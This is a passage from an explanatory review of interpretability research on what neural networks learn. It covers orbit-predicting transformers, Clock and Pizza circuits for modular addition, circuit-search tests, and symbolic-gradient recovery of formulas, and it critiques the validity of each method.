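A control makes this result more convincing. When the procedure was repeated with a simple predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities, symbolic regression with PySR recovered Newton's law from all five samples. The method could therefore find the law when the predictions were good enough.

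The control had an advantage, though. The transformer received only positions, plus two force measurements from each test system. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but the planets were so much lighter than their stars that a planet's mass hardly affected its path. Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which can be inferred from the motion of both bodies. The regression still returned an incorrect law, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, so missing information probably isn't the main explanation.

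It is less clear what the strange formulas describe. They come from the model's output on a new task, after further training, and not from the steps by which it predicts positions. Five formulas also don't imply five laws inside the network, because when no short formula fits well, the best-scoring one can easily change from sample to sample, as it did for sparse regression on noisy data. A second test by Vafa and colleagues avoids this problem. They trained copies of the model on 100 small data sets whose answers were simple functions of the masses, positions and velocities. The copies often made similar predictions for orbits with very different physical states. Together, the tests are good evidence that the model doesn't apply Newtonian mechanics to new tasks, but they don't show how it predicts orbits, and a geometric rule like Kepler's, with no forces in it, would fit the results.

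The same study suggests that such models instead learn to group together situations that allow the same next steps. Models trained on the board game Othello nearly always predicted legal moves. After further training to write out the board, the models often got it wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The original training rewarded only predicting the next move, so it did little to make the models distinguish boards with the same legal moves.

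*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) says it is unclear why the orbit model failed and makes this its central question. The architecture is an obvious possible cause. Vafa and colleagues note that other researchers had recovered Newton's law from a graph network trained on orbits, after modifying the network's design.

Larger scientific models are harder to judge. In *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) examined Walrus, a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters that predicts the behaviour of fluids. They trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer and compared its 22,528 features with enstrophy, a measure of how much a fluid swirls. In one simulation, the best feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy, far above their chance threshold of 0.30. But about 10% of the features also passed that threshold. Enstrophy falls over time in these flows, so any feature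 that fades during the simulation will correlate with it. Features also behaved differently from one time step to the next, and the researchers found no clean match between them and the quantities physicists use.

### Two ways to add on a clock

To study a network's own computation, it helps to choose a task whose answer is trivial. In modular addition, numbers wrap around after reaching n, so on a 12-hour clock 9 + 5 = 2. Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that a small transformer had learned to do this with trigonometry. In the notation of *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), the network represents a number a as a point on a circle,

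[cos(2πfa/n), sin(2πfa/n)]

where f, the frequency, is the number of turns the point makes as a goes from 0 to n. Let A and B be the angles for the two inputs. The network can add them with the standard identities

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

When the sum passes n, the point goes past a full turn, so the sum wraps around automatically. The network then scores each possible answer c, with angle C, by cos(A + B − C), which is largest for the right answer. Adding the scores from several frequencies widens the gap between the right answer and the others.

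Nanda and colleagues based this account on observation and intervention. The network's weights and activations consisted mostly of sines and cosines at a few frequencies. Removing those frequencies ruined its performance, while removing the others did little harm.

Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, also in 2023, found that similar networks can use another method. They named the method above the Clock and the alternative the Pizza. A Pizza network adds the two points as arrows, without multiplying anything:

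cos A + cos B = 2 cos((A − B)/2) cos((A + B)/2)

The sines combine in the same way. The resulting arrow points along the line halfway between the two inputs, and its length depends on how far apart they are. On a 12-hour clock with one frequency, three sums with the same answer look like this:

| Sum | Clock: total angle | Pizza: direction of arrow | Pizza: length of arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 o'clock | 1 o'clock | 2 |
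| 9 + 5 = 2 | 2 o'clock | 7 o'clock | 1 |
| 10 + 4 = 2 | 2 o'clock | none | 0 |

Later layers have to map opposite directions, such as 1 and 7 o'clock, to the same answer. For 10 + 4, the arrows cancel, so the network needs another frequency.

Symbolic regression on the answers would give a + b modulo n for both networks, so it could not distinguish them. Zhong and colleagues instead used two metrics on which the methods should differ. "Distance irrelevance" measures whether the network's scores depend on the difference between a and b, as they do in a Pizza network. "Gradient symmetricity" measures whether small changes to the two inputs' representations affect the output equally, as they must if the network uses only the sum.

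The distinction may matter less at a higher level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both kinds of network carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies, for example, that the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 4 together determine any number from 0 to 11. One Pizza network adds modulo 59 and has a group of neurons with frequency 15. Raising a by 4 moves its point 4 × 15/59, or about 1.02, turns around the circle. This brings it almost back to where it started, so these neurons respond nearly identically to a and a + 4. Each group of neurons therefore narrows the answer to a set of spaced-out candidates, and groups with other frequencies rule out the wrong ones.

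Whether the two networks use the same algorithm therefore depends on the chosen equivalence class. They combine their groups of neurons in the same way but differ in how each group combines a and b. Predicting which sums a network is likely to get wrong requires the finer description of how each group combines a and b, because in a Pizza the signal at a given frequency fades when the two inputs lie opposite each other.

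### Circuits in a network that writes formulas

The symbolic-regression transformer in *Explaining the Explainer* has an encoder that reads the data points and a decoder that writes the formula symbol by symbol. The study's search method, PATCHES, looks for the parts of the encoder that make the decoder write a particular operator. An evolutionary algorithm proposes sets of components and minimises

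number of components + 100 × total shortfall in performance

For each operator, the researchers used 100 formulas to search for a circuit and 400 new ones to test it. The circuit had to be faithful, complete and minimal. To be faithful, it had to perform within 10 percentage points of the full network. To be complete, ablating it had to bring the network's performance below 25%, a simpler test than the one Wang and colleagues used.

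Of 28 circuits, 13 passed all three tests. The completeness test is weak here, because the circuits contained 40% to 78% of the network's components, and removing that many would probably destroy most behaviours. The test was also hard to apply to addition. Even with every component replaced by its average value on formulas without a plus sign, the network ranked the plus sign among its top three choices 99% of the time, because plus signs were so common in its training data.

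The faithfulness test has a gap too. The search penalises a circuit only for doing worse than the network, not for doing better. The researchers found two circuits for the logarithm by replacing other components with averages, one selected by accuracy and the other by logits:

| | Components | Logarithm ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | all | 31% |
| Circuit selected by accuracy | 50 | 66% |
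| Circuit selected by logits | 47 | 0% |

Each circuit met the faithfulness threshold for the score used to select it, yet neither behaves like the network. The study's written definition of faithfulness limits how far a circuit's accuracy can be above or below the network's, so the first circuit should have failed.

The study also compared its approach with methods that don't test a whole circuit. A probe, a small classifier used to read information from a component's activations, was accurate even on components outside the circuits. The difference in accuracy between components inside and outside the circuits was statistically significant only for the logarithm. When the researchers ranked components by their individual effects and restored them in that order, the first 50 brought no improvement for the sine. Even the circuits that passed every test don't explain how the encoder recognises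 a sine wave in a set of points.

### Stating what was recovered

A neuron may contain a familiar quantity in a distorted form, such as the cube of a system's energy. The usual test for symbolic recovery, which allows only a constant offset or factor, would reject it. Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Regression Gradients*, proposes a broader equivalence class. A neuron f encodes a quantity g if f = φ(g), where φ is any invertible function. Nobody needs to know φ to check this, because the chain rule gives

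∇f = φ′(g)∇g

so the two gradients always lie along the same line. Take g = x₁² + 2x₂² and f = g³. At the point (1, 1), the gradient of g is (2, 4) and the gradient of f is (54, 108), which is 27 times as long but has the same direction. Wetzel's program scales the neuron's gradients to length 1 and searches for a formula whose scaled gradients match them.

Wetzel tested the method on networks trained to sort points into two classes, using six known rules, and reports four exact recoveries and two approximations. One apparent failure shows how easily someone can choose the wrong answer key. The true boundary was

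x₁x₂/D = 1, where D = (x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)²

and the search returned x₁x₂ − D. Wetzel suggests that the program approximated the division. But x₁x₂/D is greater than 1 exactly when x₁x₂ − D is greater than 0, so both formulas put every point in the same class. Noise aside, the labels gave the network no reason to learn the division, and it may well have learned the subtraction.

The result for the boundary x₁² + 3x₁x₂ + 2x₂² = 5 deserves more suspicion. The search found a weighted sum of x₁ and x₂, and Wetzel points out that its square is close to the true expression. But the true boundary is a hyperbola, and a weighted sum can only produce straight lines. The lines match the hyperbola well where x₁ and x₂ have the same sign and badly elsewhere.

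Patel and Wetzel (2025), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients*, applied the method to individual neurons. They trained networks to judge whether two measurements came from the same trajectory, which encourages a neuron to encode a quantity that stays constant along it, such as energy. For a mass on a spring, the search returned v² + x², which is twice the energy. In all 12 tests, the search found a formula that at least approximately matched the known quantity. But Patel and Wetzel picked the formula closest to the known answer from a list of candidates, which nobody could do for an undiscovered law.

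In some cases their network had learned only a polynomial approximation, like the network in the pendulum example. They fixed this by widening the range of the training data, although the polynomial was already a correct description of the original network.

With only one input variable, the method also can't tell one formula from another, because all gradients lie along the same line, so every formula falls into the same equivalence class.

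### Which checks caught the errors?

Fit alone caught the fewest errors, and it could also turn scattered mistakes into what looked like a mechanism. Tan and colleagues asked a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to multiply three-digit numbers x₀ and x₁, and fitted a formula to its answers. The correct product was among the candidates, but the selection rule preferred

x₁(x₀ + 1/(1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀))

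They interpret extra terms like this one as systematic errors in the model's arithmetic. For nearly every three-digit x₀, the fraction changes the result by about 1% at most. It becomes very large when x₀ is 132, 223, 842 or 933, where 31.3 sin x₀ is almost exactly 1.66. Nothing in decimal multiplication makes these numbers special, so the sine probably just helped the formula fit a few bad answers.

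Substituting a formula back into the network is a stronger check, because the rest of the network then has to work with it. Tan and colleagues replaced three of the 28 MLPs in another language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each takes in 1,536 numbers, too many for symbolic regression, so they compressed the inputs to 32 numbers and the outputs to 8. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave the model as uncertain as it is:

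| In place of the three MLPs | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No change | 10.62 |
| The same MLPs with compressed inputs and outputs | 13.73 |
| Formulas with compressed inputs and outputs | 13.76 |
| The input, passed on unchanged | 17.59 |

The modified model ran 8.3% faster, but its predictions were clearly worse. Compression caused 99% of the decline. The formulas looked nearly perfect when compared only with the compressed MLPs, but substituting them into the full model revealed how much the compression had discarded. It would also help to run a control that fixes the eight output numbers at their averages. If that also gave a perplexity near 13.8, the formulas would be contributing very little.

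Substitution can't show that a formula gives the right output by the wrong steps. If someone replaced the middle of a Pizza network with the Clock's formula and adapted the later layers to it, every answer would still be correct. To detect the error, a researcher has to intervene on an intermediate quantity, for example by running the original network on 10 + 4 and overwriting the combined signal at one frequency with its value from 1 + 1. This would change nothing in a Clock network, because both sums have the same total angle, but in a Pizza network it would change the signal from zero to an arrow of length 2.
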